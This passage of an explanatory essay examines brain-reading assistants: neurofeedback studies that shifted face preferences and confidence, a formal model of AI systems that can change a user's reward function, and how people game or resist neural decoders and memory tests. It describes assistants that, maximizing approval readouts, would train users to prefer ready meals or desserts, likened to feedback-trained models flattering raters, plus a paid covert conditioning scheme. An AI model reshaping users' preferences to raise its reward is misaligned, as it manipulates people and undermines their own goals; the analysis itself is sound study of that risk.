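In another version of the three-month example, the user who asked the household assistant to help them eat less sugar no longer wants to cut down. The approval readout again rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and the user again eats more sugar than before, but now they say they love the desserts and have dropped the plan. This is a *preference shift*, in which the user's preference changes along with the readout.

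In a proxy failure, the user's goal *g* does not change, so the user may still complain, and the complaint contradicts the readout. In a preference shift, both *g* and the stated instruction *s* change, so the readout agrees with what the user says, and comparing the two does not reveal the shift. An old record of the user's wishes would show that those wishes had changed, but not whether the user had thought it over or the assistant had conditioned them.

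*Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the same point about AI in general. If alignment only means satisfying the preferences people express, that definition does not distinguish a system that respects their agency from one that shapes what they want. For a brain-reading assistant, the worry matters only if training a brain signal can change a preference. The most direct evidence on this comes from fMRI experiments.

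### Training people to like or dislike a face

Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues (2016), in *Differential Activation Patterns in the Same Brain Region*, used decoded neurofeedback to shift people's preferences for faces. In a pilot with three people, they compared seven brain regions and found that activity in the cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of each hemisphere, best reflected how much people liked a face. The main experiment had 30 participants:

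1. Each participant rated 400 photographs of faces from 1 (least liked) to 10 (most liked). From the faces that the participant found neutral, the researchers randomly picked 15 for training and another 15 for comparison.
2. The participant rated faces again in the scanner. The researchers used these data to build a decoder that estimated the rating from the pattern of activity in the cingulate cortex.
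3. On three days of training, the participant repeatedly saw one of the 15 training faces and then tried to "somehow" regulate their brain activity so that a green disk would appear as large as possible. Larger disks earned a larger bonus.
4. Twenty minutes after the training ended, the participant rated the faces once more.

For 12 participants, the disk was larger when the decoder estimated a higher rating, and for another 12, it was larger when the estimate was lower. Both groups had the same instructions, and nobody knew what the disk measured. A control group of six saw the same pictures without neurofeedback.

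Participants trained toward liking rated the training faces higher than before, and those trained toward disliking rated them lower. The control group's ratings of the training faces did not change significantly, nor did any group's ratings of the comparison faces. After the researchers explained the design, the trained participants guessed their group no better than chance.

The control group was very small, but the two trained groups are a good check on each other. They did the same task with the same hope of a bonus, so neither familiarity with the faces nor belief in the training easily explains why their ratings moved in opposite directions. Ordinary association with money does not explain it either. Both groups earned about the same, and association with money would normally make people like the faces more. The second group, who earned more when their brain activity indicated less liking,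 ended up liking them less.

Shibata and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.78 between how far a participant's decoded activity shifted during training and how far their ratings changed. Part of this correlation arises because the two groups moved in opposite directions, which would produce a high correlation even if the differences within each group were random. After the researchers reversed the signs in the second group to remove this effect, the correlation was still 0.57. A shift of one point in the decoded rating went with a change of about one point in the later ratings.

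The researchers measured the outcome with ordinary ratings, which did not involve the decoder. Unlike in the clothing simulation, the readout changed along with what it was meant to track, in this case the participants' stated liking, as it would if their preferences had shifted.

### Training confidence without ability

A second experiment changed how people judged their own decisions. In *Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance* (Cortese, Amano and colleagues, 2016), participants watched moving dots, decided whether they were drifting left or right, and rated their confidence on a four-point scale. A decoder learned to tell high from low confidence using activity in the frontal and parietal lobes. Of the 17 participants, ten went on to the neurofeedback training. The others could not or did not want to return, or their brain activity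 was too hard to decode.

Each of the ten participants trained for two days toward high confidence and two days toward low confidence, at least a week apart. Half started with high and half with low. Confidence rose in nine of the ten after the high-confidence training and fell in seven of the ten after the low-confidence training. If each change were equally likely to go either way, 16 or more of the 20 changes would be in the trained direction about 0.6% of the time, although this treats both results from one person as independent. Accuracy on the dots did not change. When asked the order of their training, five participants guessed correctly and four incorrectly.

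There is much better evidence that the training can raise confidence than that it can lower it. In Cortese and colleagues' model of the data, the first week of high-confidence training raised confidence ratings by 0.37 points, while low-confidence training lowered them by only about a third as much. The fall was barely significant in a one-sided test, and only after a correction for the weaker results in the second week. In the model, an estimated 83% of the first week's change remained a week later.

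Confidence rose mainly on wrong answers, so after the upward training, participants' ratings were a worse guide to whether they were right. This matters for an assistant that asks "Are you sure?" before it acts, because a user's certainty might change without their judgment improving.

The training may have changed only how people reported their confidence. Cortese and colleagues admit that this is hard to rule out with any experiment, because confidence has to be measured through behavior. They point out that the buttons for each rating changed from trial to trial, so participants could not have learned a particular finger movement. A general habit of giving higher ratings should also have affected right and wrong answers about equally. The same doubt applies to the faces, where the only evidence of liking is a rating between 1 and 10.

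### Replications, criticisms and newer results

*The Current Evidence Levels for Biofeedback and Neurofeedback Interventions in Treating Depression*, a 2021 review, adds small samples and weak control conditions to the concern about placebo effects raised earlier. In *Toward a comprehensive understanding of the neural mechanisms of decoded neurofeedback*, Shibata, Lisi and colleagues (2019) argue that such objections mostly apply to older methods, in which participants know a strategy and the feedback reflects the average activity of a whole region. Only two of 90 participants in decoded neurofeedback experiments reported occasionally using a strategy related to the target. Breathing and heartbeat affect the fMRI signal broadly, so they are unlikely to produce a fine pattern in one region, and even less likely to increase liking in one group and decrease it in another.

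The 2019 review also cites a double-blind experiment, in which neither the participants nor the experimenters knew who was receiving which training. The experiment replicated an earlier reduction in fear responses. This supports the method in general, but it does not replicate the change in how much people liked faces.

Only a few groups in the world have run decoded neurofeedback studies, according to *The DecNef collection, fMRI data from closed-loop decoded neurofeedback experiments*. The collection treats the 2016 confidence paper and a 2017 paper on the same subject as one study, so the second paper does not independently confirm the first. Mitsuo Kawato co-authored the face and confidence experiments and the 2019 review, and he is an inventor on patents for related technology. None of this makes the findings wrong, but a replication by an unconnected laboratory would be stronger evidence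 than another analysis by the same people.

A newer trial shows that people's brain responses can change while what they say stays the same. In *A double-blind trial of decoded neurofeedback intervention for specific phobias* (2024), Cushing, Lau and colleagues worked with people who had at least two animal phobias. A computer chose one of the feared animals, such as spiders, and rewarded participants when activity in their visual cortex matched the pattern for that animal. The other phobia served as a control. To avoid showing participants the animals they feared, the researchers built the decoder that detected these patterns from the brain activity of 22 people without phobias.

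After the training, the amygdala, a region involved in reacting to threats, responded significantly less to the target animal but not to the control animal. Self-reported fear of the target hardly changed, from 3.63 to 3.87. Cushing and colleagues had predicted this from their earlier work. They suggest that pictures of animals may have been too mild to show a change in felt fear, or that the training acts more on automatic responses than on experience. Because of the pandemic, they could analyze only 18 people instead of the planned 30, and there was no follow-up visit. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that training a brain signal will generally change a person's feelings too.

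EEG, which the imagined headband would use, gives another reason for doubt. In *A double‐blind randomized controlled trial of personalized upper‐alpha neurofeedback* (2026), children with ADHD trained one of their brain rhythms for eight weeks. The rhythm changed clearly, but their core symptoms improved about as much as those of children who received sham training. *PTSD therapy with fMRI-decoded neurofeedback bypassing conscious exposure*, by Chiba, Ide and colleagues, sets out a plan for a randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled trial that may provide a larger test of decoded neurofeedback.

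### From neutral faces to considered goals

A rating of 5 out of 10 for a stranger's face is about the easiest preference to change. The participant has no reasons for the rating, has made no plans around it and loses nothing if it changes. Someone who wants to eat less sugar may have a diabetic parent, a doctor's warning and a promise to a partner. Each of these could remind them of the goal after training had weakened it. Results with neutral faces don't show how much training it would take to overcome such reasons, or whether any amount would be enough.

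The experiment also measured ratings of faces rather than choices, so participants never had to act on their new preferences. The only test of those preferences came 20 minutes after the training. Twelve people in each group are enough to establish a sizable average effect under these conditions, but not to show much about how susceptibility varies across a population.

However, an assistant might undermine a considered goal without changing it directly. A plan to eat less sugar depends on dozens of small choices, such as between a pear and a pudding, and many of these involve weak preferences much like those for neutral faces. If the user came to like puddings slightly more, the plan would become harder to keep, and they might eventually give it up for reasons that seem entirely their own. Nobody has tested this, and it could happen only if the trained liking lasted outside the scanner and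 added up over many choices.

### A model in which the reward function can change

The usual mathematics of reinforcement learning doesn't specify what an assistant should aim for if it could change the user's preferences, because it assumes a fixed reward function. A standard Markov decision process has a set of possible situations, a set of actions, probabilities for how each action changes the situation, and one reward function that scores every step.

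Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend this to what they call a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. The person can be in different cognitive states, which include preferences but also beliefs and moods, and each state has its own reward function. With *w* for the outside situation and *g* for the person's current preference, the probabilities take this form:

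P(*w*ₜ₊₁, *g*ₜ₊₁ | *w*ₜ, *g*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

An action *a* can therefore change what the person wants as well as what happens to them. Each step has several possible scores, because R_*g*(*a*) depends on which *g* is used. The model is *normatively ambiguous* if no single way of acting is best under every preference the person could come to have.

Consider an assistant that finds fresh meals hard to plan but can supply ready meals without any trouble. The following scores are invented:

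| What the assistant does on one evening | Score by the original preference | Score by the new preference |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the user to cook | 3 | 3 |
| Helps with a fresh meal | 6 | 3 |
| Serves a ready meal and trains the user to like it | −4 | 9 |

The user starts with the original preference. To keep the sums short, a single ready meal changes the preference for good, while the other two options leave it alone. Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what the assistant should maximize, and over ten evenings they give these results:

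| Notion of alignment | Preference used for scoring | Best plan |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The one the user has each evening | Ready meals every evening (77 points, against 60 for fresh meals) |
| Final reward | The one the user has at the end | Ready meals every evening (90 against 60) |
| Initial reward | The one the user had at the start | Fresh meals (60 against −40) |
| Natural shifts reward | The one the user would have had without the assistant | Fresh meals, if the original preference would have lasted |
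| Constrained real-time reward | The one the user has each evening, with any influence on it forbidden | Fresh meals |
| Myopic reward | The current one, looking only one evening ahead | Fresh meals |
| Privileged reward | One that the designers declare correct | Depends on the designers |
| ParetoUD | All those the user could come to have | At least seven fresh meals, at most three ready meals |

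### What the eight notions get wrong

An assistant that maximizes the sum of an accurate approval readout pursues real-time reward. Like the tutor that plans ten rounds ahead, it accepts an early loss for later gains, and ready meals give it the higher total once it plans at least five evenings ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a person with two possible preferences and an irreversible change between them. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, an assistant that plans far enough ahead always has an incentive to cause the change.

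Final reward is even more permissive. An assistant maximizing it would choose the ready meal even if it planned only one evening ahead, because the user judges the meal after the assistant has changed their preference. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to the usual way of training language models on human feedback. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so an answer can score higher by flattering or persuading them.

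Initial reward protects the user here, but it preserves whatever preference the user has when measurement begins. If the company installed this version after the user had already changed, the assistant would serve ready meals indefinitely and resist any return to the old taste. Asking again every month would not help, since the user would sincerely repeat the new preference. A user may also change their mind for good reasons. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that systems tied strongly to people's past preferences become more and more misaligned as circumstances change.

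An assistant that maximizes initial reward can even cause a person to lose the preference it is serving. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but becoming one would make him dislike the life. An assistant that served his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and keep him at it even after he came to hate it.

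Natural shifts reward and constrained real-time reward both depend on knowing how the user would have developed without the assistant, which is hard to know for someone who has used one every day for two years. Both also rule out improving on that development, which is the purpose of a tutor or a therapy program. Myopic reward works in the dinner example only because the first ready meal is unpleasant. If the user had originally rated that meal a 7, the assistant would serve it on the first evening and change the user's preference without planning ahead.

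ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, requires "unambiguous desirability" (UD), which means that the assistant's behavior must score at least as high as having no assistant under every preference the user could come to have. Among the plans that pass, it selects those that cannot score higher under one preference without scoring lower under another. But the requirement applies to total scores. Seven fresh meals and three ready meals score 30 under the original preference, the same as ten evenings without help, so the plan passes even though the first ready meal is enough to change the user's preference.

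The same notion can also be too strict. If the new preference gave a fresh meal 2 points instead of 3, ten fresh meals would fail, because they would score 20 by that preference while ten evenings without help would score 30. A preference the user does not have would then block help they want. The assistant could pass only by never helping or by including at least one ready meal. In many of Carroll and colleagues' examples, doing nothing is the only behavior that passes.

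That leaves privileged reward, which gives a sensible result if the designers choose the right preference, but they can't work out which one is right from the scores. Carroll and colleagues show this with two stories that have identical scores. In one, a system can turn a man into a conspiracy theorist, who then wants more conspiracy content. In the other, a digital personal trainer can nudge a tired woman to exercise, and she is then glad of the nudges. Most people would favor the original preference in the first story and the new one in the second, so no formula that uses only the scores can match both judgments.

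The argument depends partly on what the DR-MDP model leaves out. Carroll and colleagues note that it cannot directly represent a preference about having one's preferences changed. The model also doesn't record who asked for the change or who knew about it. A fuller model could include these facts, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each.

### Is the new preference the user's own?

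Philosophers call a preference *adaptive* if it has adjusted to the options a person has. The classic example is the fox in the fable who cannot reach some grapes and decides they must be sour. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), distrusted such preferences because they form without the person noticing, and he contrasted them with deliberately changing one's own desires. The user who now loves ready meals resembles the fox, but the fox gets some comfort from adjusting to what he cannot have. The user could have had fresh meals all along, and the change mainly made the assistant's job easier.

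Adapting a preference to what is possible is not always a mistake. If a runner with ruined knees comes to love swimming, it would be odd to call that love fake. *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (Donald Bruckner, 2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are rational and that the test is whether the person endorses them on reflection.

This test is difficult to apply to a brain-reading assistant because training might affect the user's reflection too. The confidence experiment changed how sure people were without changing how often they were right. This suggests that feeling certain is weak evidence that a preference is sound, especially if the assistant has been rewarding that feeling. The experiment does not show that an assistant could train someone to endorse a new preference, because judging the direction of dots is far simpler than reflecting on one's life.

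Another approach is to judge a change in preference by how it came about. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI should follow "legitimate" changes in a person's moral preferences and may ignore others, and that telling them apart requires understanding the mechanism behind each change. The clearest legitimate cases are changes that come from deliberating over the relevant information. This standard is hard to meet for everyday tastes, since few people come to like a food such as olives by deliberating.

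In *Online Manipulation* (2018), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum treat manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people decide. Decoded neurofeedback can be unusually well hidden, because participants may know they are being trained and still be unable to tell in which direction. Being open with users would therefore mean telling them not only that the headband reads brain activity, but also which preference the training affects and which way it pushes.

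### Three ways to acquire a taste

Suppose a user asks the assistant to train them to enjoy exercise. They know about the training, chose its direction and can stop it. Even if they dislike the first ten runs, the new enjoyment is their own on almost any account, because they already wanted the change. This fits Elster's idea of deliberately changing one's desires, although the user does it through a machine. Their request still doesn't cover every change the training might cause, such as becoming unable to rest when they have an injured ankle.

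The problem is harder when the user wants to stop the training halfway. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman who tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later orders fast food. She gave the first instruction with exactly this moment in mind, which is a reason to hold her to it. But if an assistant never let people revise such instructions, giving one would be dangerous. It is therefore sensible to decide, before the training starts, how the user can cancel it.

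The shift may also be an unnoticed side effect. Suppose a music assistant responds faster when the readout is high, and ambient music happens to raise the readout. After a year the user loves ambient music, though nobody planned or hid the change. People pick up tastes from older siblings and the radio in much this way, and few would want an assistant to reverse them. If the user learned exactly how this happened and didn't mind, there would be little left to object to.

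The same accident with desserts is more serious because it conflicts with a plan the user had made. Their new love of pudding is real and is good evidence of what they would enjoy tonight, but it is weaker evidence that they have abandoned the plan, which existed to guard against such temptations. An assistant that found this conflict should tell the user about it instead of quietly assuming the newer preference is the valid one.

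In the last case, a ready-meal company pays the assistant's maker to increase sales. The assistant shows the company's dishes and rewards approving brain activity without telling the user. *Neurofeedback* treats the face and confidence experiments as evidence that fMRI neurofeedback can alter mental functions precisely, as this scheme would require. A consumer headband is far from being able to do this. The face experiment needed a scanner, a decoder fitted to each person and three days of paid effort.

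If the scheme worked, the user might enjoy the meals as much as someone who had discovered them by chance. Taking the meals away would then be a real loss, and the user might want to keep the taste even after learning where it came from. But the company could not cite the user's enjoyment as proof that it had served the user's interests. It would have produced that enjoyment to sell the meals, and the first meal scored −4 under the user's original preference.

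## How users learn to steer, fool or resist a decoder

In most of the cases so far, the assistant changes the user, but users can also influence the assistant. Someone who wears a headband every day will learn something about what it responds to. They might use that knowledge to convey their intentions more clearly (*skill*), to make the decoder report a state they are not in so as to influence the assistant (*gaming*), or to try to hide a state they are in from the decoder (*resistance*).

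The same mental act can steer, fool or resist a decoder. Suppose a user discovers that remembering an infuriating phone call with an insurance company lowers the approval readout to 0.2. If the manual says that a low readout skips the current song, remembering the call is a skill, much like imagining a hand movement to move a cursor. If the assistant instead treats a low readout as real annoyance and works faster in response, a user who calmly remembers the call to get quicker service is fooling it. A user enjoying a dessert they had sworn off is resisting the decoder if they remember the call to keep it from detecting their enjoyment.

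Much the same brain activity could count as gaming the decoder in one case and not in another, depending on what the readout is supposed to mean and what the user feels. A user who calls up a memory may even become angry for real, but they are still gaming the decoder if the assistant treats that anger as a complaint about its service.

### Learning to produce a clearer signal

The clearest recent evidence of skill with EEG comes from a study of imagined speech. Bhadra, Giraud and Marchesotti (2025), in *Learning to operate an imagined speech Brain-Computer Interface*, trained 15 healthy people to control an interface by imagining that they were repeating one of two syllables, roughly "faw" and "ghee". Each of the five daily sessions had two parts:

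1. The participant imagined each syllable 40 times while a battery on the screen filled up by itself. The researchers used this EEG to build that day's decoder, which weighed the signal's strength at 35 frequencies and 61 electrodes.
2. The participant imagined each syllable another 40 times, but now the decoder controlled the battery. It filled when the decoder's output moved toward the correct syllable and drained when the output moved away, with a delay of about a tenth of a second.

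Control, measured as the share of decoder outputs that matched the correct syllable, rose from 55% on the first day to 70% on the fifth. Eleven of the 15 people improved, and those with the best overall control tended to improve the most.

The gain probably came from the participants learning to produce more distinct brain activity, not from the decoders. The researchers built a new decoder every day, but always in the same way and from the same number of trials. The syllables also became easier to tell apart in the part of the experiment without feedback.

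Another ten people trained with a battery that showed successes but not setbacks, and they did not improve significantly. Bhadra and colleagues conclude that learning requires continuous, accurate feedback. That is a strong conclusion to draw from such a small group, especially since, unlike the other participants, its members also heard a metronome-like sound that set the pace of their imagined syllables.

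Some of the control may have come from muscles. The researchers told participants not to move, mouth or whisper, and placed electrodes over two facial muscles to check. A decoder that used only those muscle signals could still tell the syllables apart better than chance. Without feedback, it was more accurate than the EEG decoder. With feedback, the EEG decoder was more accurate, and only its accuracy rose significantly over the five days.

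Bhadra and colleagues infer that the learning took place in the brain signals. The evidence favors that view but does not quite settle it. People whose muscle signals became easier to decode also tended to gain more control, though the correlation of 0.50 narrowly missed statistical significance. The EEG frequencies that became more useful with training, between 52 and 66 Hz, are also ones that muscle activity often contaminates.

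When a user gives a deliberate command, it hardly matters if a faint tensing of the lips helps the decoder pick the right syllable. In an approval readout, the same muscle contamination would give users an easy way to cheat, because electrodes on the forehead sit right above the muscles that produce a frown, and anyone can frown without being annoyed. The participants in the syllable study had no reason to cheat this way, and nothing indicates that any of them tensed their muscles on purpose.

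### Keeping a thought out of the readout

The best-known demonstration of resistance is a 2023 study by Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues. They used fMRI to record three people listening to 16 hours of stories, and trained a decoder for each person that produced text with roughly the same meaning as what the person heard. NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023) reports that the decoder could no longer reproduce the story being played when participants named and imagined animals, or silently told themselves a different story.

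The researchers also found that a decoder trained on one person failed on another, so decoding someone seemed to require hours of their cooperation. That protection has since weakened. *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models*, a 2026 paper on mapping the brain's response to meaning, cites studies that transferred decoders between people by matching their brain responses to silent films. The new person still has to lie in a scanner, but may only have to watch a film and need not know what the recording is for.

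Resistance matters more with implants, because they read speech much better. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) studied four people with ALS or a stroke who had electrodes in their motor cortex. Imagined words produced patterns similar to those of attempted speech, but weaker. The researchers decoded imagined sentences from three of the participants in real time, getting 14% to 33% of words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary.

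They then looked for inner speech that nobody had asked for. Two participants counted colored shapes on a grid without being told how to count. The researchers limited the decoder's output to number words, and the decoded numbers tended to rise as the counting went on. In another test, the same two people either thought about something verbal, such as a favorite movie quote, or tried to clear their minds. The decoder produced an average of 22 words per verbal prompt for one person and 9 for the other, compared with about 6 and 5 when they tried to clear their minds. It picked up that they were thinking verbally, but most of its output was gibberish, far from a transcript of their thoughts.

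In one experiment, a participant memorized sequences of three arrows, either by saying the directions to herself or by picturing them. She remembered every sequence correctly with both methods, but the directions were significantly easier to decode when she used words. A person might therefore hide information from a decoder, at least something as simple as arrow directions, by holding it in a form that the electrodes don't pick up well.

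Kunz and colleagues also tried to make the decoder itself ignore inner speech. They added recordings of inner speech to the training data for decoders of attempted speech and labeled them as silence. This largely stopped the decoder from responding to inner speech and hardly affected its accuracy on attempted speech. The method could work because motor cortex also carries a signal that distinguishes trying to speak from imagining it. The researchers tested it only on recordings.

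One decoder of inner speech displayed nothing until the participant unlocked it by silently saying "chittychittybangbang", a phrase people rarely think by accident. In 80 trials with one participant, half of them with the phrase, the system correctly unlocked or stayed locked 79 times (98.75%).

That is impressive for a first attempt but leaves a lot of uncertainty about how the system would perform in daily life. The researchers set the language model to expect the phrase half of the time, but at home it would be rare. They also ran only 40 trials without the phrase. Even if the system had stayed locked in all of them, the true rate of unwanted unlocking could still be as high as about 7%, which someone who talks to themselves all day would notice.

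A user who has learned the unlocking phrase no longer has to keep thoughts private by thinking about animals, but must rely on the manufacturer to leave the lock in place.

People can also spoil the recording. *Identifying Criteria for the Evaluation of the Implications of Brain Reading*, a 2017 analysis of mental privacy, points out that small muscle movements can make a whole dataset unusable, but researchers usually notice when one person's data are much noisier than everyone else's. Daydreaming or performing a task halfheartedly is harder to detect. In a home, where users chew, laugh and walk around, deliberate noise might not stand out.

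### Beating memory tests

Researchers have studied resistance most thoroughly in concealed information tests, which are meant to show whether a suspect recognizes details of a crime. The examiner presents one detail that only the culprit would know, such as the stolen ring, among similar items that mean nothing to anyone. Recognition tends to evoke a *P300*, an EEG wave that peaks roughly 300 milliseconds or more after the item appears. The examiner compares the responses to the ring and the other items, so a guilty person can try to beat the test by weakening the response to the ring or strengthening all the others.

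People can game a memory test to conceal what they know by strengthening their brain's response to the irrelevant items, and this is surprisingly easy. According to *Evidence of memory from brain data*, a 2020 review, they can wiggle a toe when certain irrelevant items appear, or silently say their own name, which an observer has almost no chance of spotting. This makes the irrelevant items meaningful too. For *Lying in the scanner* (2011), Ganis, Rosenfeld and colleagues trained people to use such covert actions during an fMRI test. The test identified every deceptive participant when they didn't use the actions, but its accuracy fell to 33% when they did.

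Users resist a decoder in the strict sense when they weaken the brain response it is meant to detect. In *Intentional retrieval suppression can conceal guilty knowledge in ERP memory detection tests* (2013), Bergström, Anderson and colleagues asked people to stop themselves from remembering a mock crime when they saw reminders of it. Their memory-related EEG activity shrank, and the test caught fewer of them. The researchers regard this as evidence against a core assumption of such tests, that people cannot control the brain's markers of memory.

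Uncapher, Boyd-Meredith and colleagues (2015), in *Goal-Directed Modulation of Neural Memory Patterns*, used fMRI to scan people as they looked at faces they had studied earlier and at new ones. In one task, participants reported honestly which faces they remembered. In another, they tried to make their brains respond to old faces as if they were new, and to new faces as if they were old. A decoder could tell old faces from new ones when participants were honest. When they tried to hide their memories, its performance on individual faces broke down and in some analyses reversed.

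A decoder that is reliably wrong still contains information, so an examiner who knew that someone was using this trick to reverse the decoder's output could flip the answers back. But the output alone doesn't reveal who is using it.

Test designers have since found some ways to counter mental tricks. Early on, slower responses exposed the people who used them. Training people to perform the trick and the required button press together removed the delay. According to *Evidence of memory from brain data*, the P300 still detected more than 80% of such participants, down from over 90% without countermeasures.

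Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of mental countermeasures*, used a test that repeatedly tells people how well they are concealing what they know. Countermeasures weakened the test's ability to detect recognition from the P300 to the items. However, the P300 to the feedback still distinguished people who were hiding something from those who were not, with an AUC of 0.86. AUC is the probability that the test ranks a randomly chosen person who is hiding something above one who is not, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The participants had prepared for the items, but apparently they still cared whether their concealment had succeeded.

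Another approach is to give people too little time to resist. *Breakthrough percepts of familiar faces*, a 2026 paper, concerns tests that flash a rapid stream of images or words, in which people tend to notice something familiar without trying. In earlier work with names, people could not fool the test either by trying not to see the critical name or by trying to notice an irrelevant one. The paper gives theoretical reasons to expect the same with faces, but says this still needs to be confirmed.

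### When the decoder adapts too

In the resistance experiments by Tang and by Uncapher and colleagues, the researchers had trained the decoders in advance, so people were working against a fixed target. An assistant that learns might find a way around them. Kasahara, Oka and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI-based closed-loop fMRI system*, propose an experiment to study this contest. They call it DecNefGAN, after decoded neurofeedback and generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks improve by competing with each other. It would work as follows:

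1. The participant rates how strongly various pictures evoke some mental state, such as fear, and a model learns which image features go with high ratings for that person.
2. The researchers train a decoder to estimate the strength of the same state from fMRI.
3. An image generator creates a picture meant to intensify the state, the decoder measures the effect, and the generator uses the result to make the next picture.
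4. Meanwhile, the participant tries to change their brain activity so that the decoder can't recognize the state, and the generator tries to compensate.

This proposal comes from an opinion paper that reports no experiment. The participant is supposed to reach a different mental state and prevent the decoder from recognizing the induced one, but could do one without the other. Someone who silently lists animals while looking at a terrifying picture might confuse the decoder and still be terrified. The researchers would need a measure of fear that doesn't depend on the decoder, such as ratings or sweating, to tell these outcomes apart.

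Kasahara and colleagues acknowledge that images tailored to frighten a particular person could cause severe distress. They suggest not showing the feared thing, as in decoded neurofeedback for phobias. That would be gentler, but participants who don't know what the machine is meant to evoke would struggle to resist it deliberately.

### Can people fake a passive signal?

The memory tests are good evidence that people can fake some passive signals, even though they produce them without trying. Recognizing a face is about as involuntary as mental processes get, yet people managed to hide it. They did this by choosing what to pay attention to and what else to think about, which changed their P300s or hippocampal activity even without direct control over either.

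The weaker claim that some passive signals are hard to fake under some conditions is more plausible. Responses to the rapid streams of names are one example, and error-related potentials might be another. The 2016 cursor decoder used less than half a second of EEG after each jump, which leaves the user very little time to see the jump and fake a response. That error potentials are hard to fake is still a guess based on timing, since none of the countermeasure studies described here tested it. The user could also prepare a response if the assistant announced its actions beforehand, as it would when proposing dinner. A slow estimate of mood would be easier to manipulate, since the user could spend a minute remembering the phone call.

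Participants in these tests usually had a short session and precise instructions on how to cheat. People who wear a headband at home get no such instructions, but they have months to practice, and the assistant's behavior gives them feedback all day. These differences could matter a great deal. *Resistance of a short-term memory concealed information test*, a 2023 study of a test based on eye movements, found that individual feedback was an effective way to train people to thwart the test. A classification analysis could still detect which faces the trained people knew. These results may not carry over to brain activity, which is harder to control than eye movements.

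Trying to influence a passive signal can also backfire. *Pain Control by Co-adaptive Learning in a Brain-Machine Interface* (2020) describes a closed loop in which a computer used fMRI to estimate whether people were in pain. The researchers told participants that the computer was right about 80% of the time and would try to give them less pain if it detected any, and that they did not need to do anything. This gave participants a reason to appear to be in pain. But when they tried to help the system, for instance by strengthening their brain activity, the region the decoder relied on carried less information about their pain. Concentrating on the machine seems to have engaged the brain's own ways of regulating pain.

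These participants were in real pain and wanted the computer to detect it. They were attempting something closer to a skill than to faking, but their effort made the signal worse. A user who tries hard to be understood by an assistant could have the same problem.

### A flash of annoyance

Suppose the household assistant speeds up whenever its decoder detects annoyance. It skips the follow-up questions, puts the user's request ahead of routine jobs and orders from the faster shop. After a few weeks, the user notices that requests get done sooner when they are irritated.

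Computer scientists study situations like this as *strategic classification*. In 2016 Moritz Hardt and three co-authors described it as a game between a designer and the people a program classifies. The designer chooses a rule, and people who know the rule change their features if doing so leaves them better off overall. A designer who expects this will choose a different rule from the start.

Suppose the decoder scores annoyance from 0 to 10, and the assistant speeds up at 6 or above. If users think faster service is worth the effort of raising their score by up to 2 points, everyone whose real annoyance is at least 4 will get it. The designer notices that too many requests have become urgent and moves the threshold to 8. Faster service again goes only to people who are really at 6 or above, but those below 8 now have to exaggerate to get it. Someone who can raise the score by only 1 point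 needs a real annoyance of at least 7, and someone who cannot fake at all needs at least 8.

Correcting for gaming therefore hurts honest users and those with little control over their signals. Quite a few users could have little control, since four of the 15 people in the syllable study did not improve in five days of practice. A designer could avoid the problem by offering a button labelled "hurry up", which takes everyone the same effort to use.

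People adapt to algorithms that track their behavior. In 2024 Sarah Cen and colleagues reported an experiment in which participants used a music player with a recommendation system. Those who heard that the system relied mainly on likes and dislikes pressed these buttons 1.9 times as often as those who heard that it relied mainly on listening time. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said that they adjusted their behavior on real platforms. Some ignored things they liked so that the platform wouldn't show them too much similar content.

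Listeners who learn that a music recommender counts likes may press "like" more often. If they really like the songs, this is a skill rather than gaming, because they are honestly using a channel that works. Ignoring a song they enjoy is closer to resistance. The recommender receives the same click whether or not the like is sincere, just as a headband might record the same signal from a staged flash of annoyance as from a real one.

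Moving from buttons to brain signals requires some conjecture. People can see themselves press a button, and the button always works. Someone wearing a headband has to infer what the decoder responds to from the assistant's behavior, and the decoder is often wrong. If faster service followed 65% of annoyed moments and 35% of calm ones, the user would need about 40 of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference by ordinary statistical standards. If the assistant also sped up half of the time for unrelated reasons, the difference would halve, as in the earlier example, and the user would need almost 130 of each.

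Few people keep such records. Some would never notice the connection, and others would come to believe in a rule that doesn't exist, such as that the assistant works faster when they stare at the ceiling. But one person could work out the trick and post it online. If the trick were to clench one's jaw, anyone else could use it the same evening without mental training.

Research on strategic classification also usually assumes that faking a signal doesn't change the user's real state. That may be nearly true of a user who fakes annoyance by frowning. But a user who does it by remembering an annoying phone call has to get a little angry each time, and quick service then follows the anger. If help can condition a brain signal, repeating this could make the user more irritable. No experiment has tested this, but the designer can avoid the risk by not rewarding annoyance with faster service.

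## Whether a neural readout is independent evidence of what a person wants

The household assistant asks whether to order an almond cake. The user says no, but the approval readout is high. The assistant now has two conflicting pieces of evidence about whether the user wants the cake. How much the readout should count depends on how well it separates things the user wants from things they don't, and on whether it adds information beyond what the user has said.

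### What makes evidence independent

People often call two pieces of evidence independent if they come from different places. Philosophers of science use a stricter definition. With *g* for the goal (here, wanting the cake or not), *p* for the readout and *s* for the stated instruction, the readout and the instruction are independent evidence about the goal if

P(*s* | *g*, *p*) = P(*s* | *g*)

In words, once the goal is known, the readout gives no further information about the instruction. To check this, a researcher would look only at occasions when the user really wanted the cake and test whether the user said no as often after high readouts as after low ones. The researcher would then repeat the test for occasions when the user did not want it.

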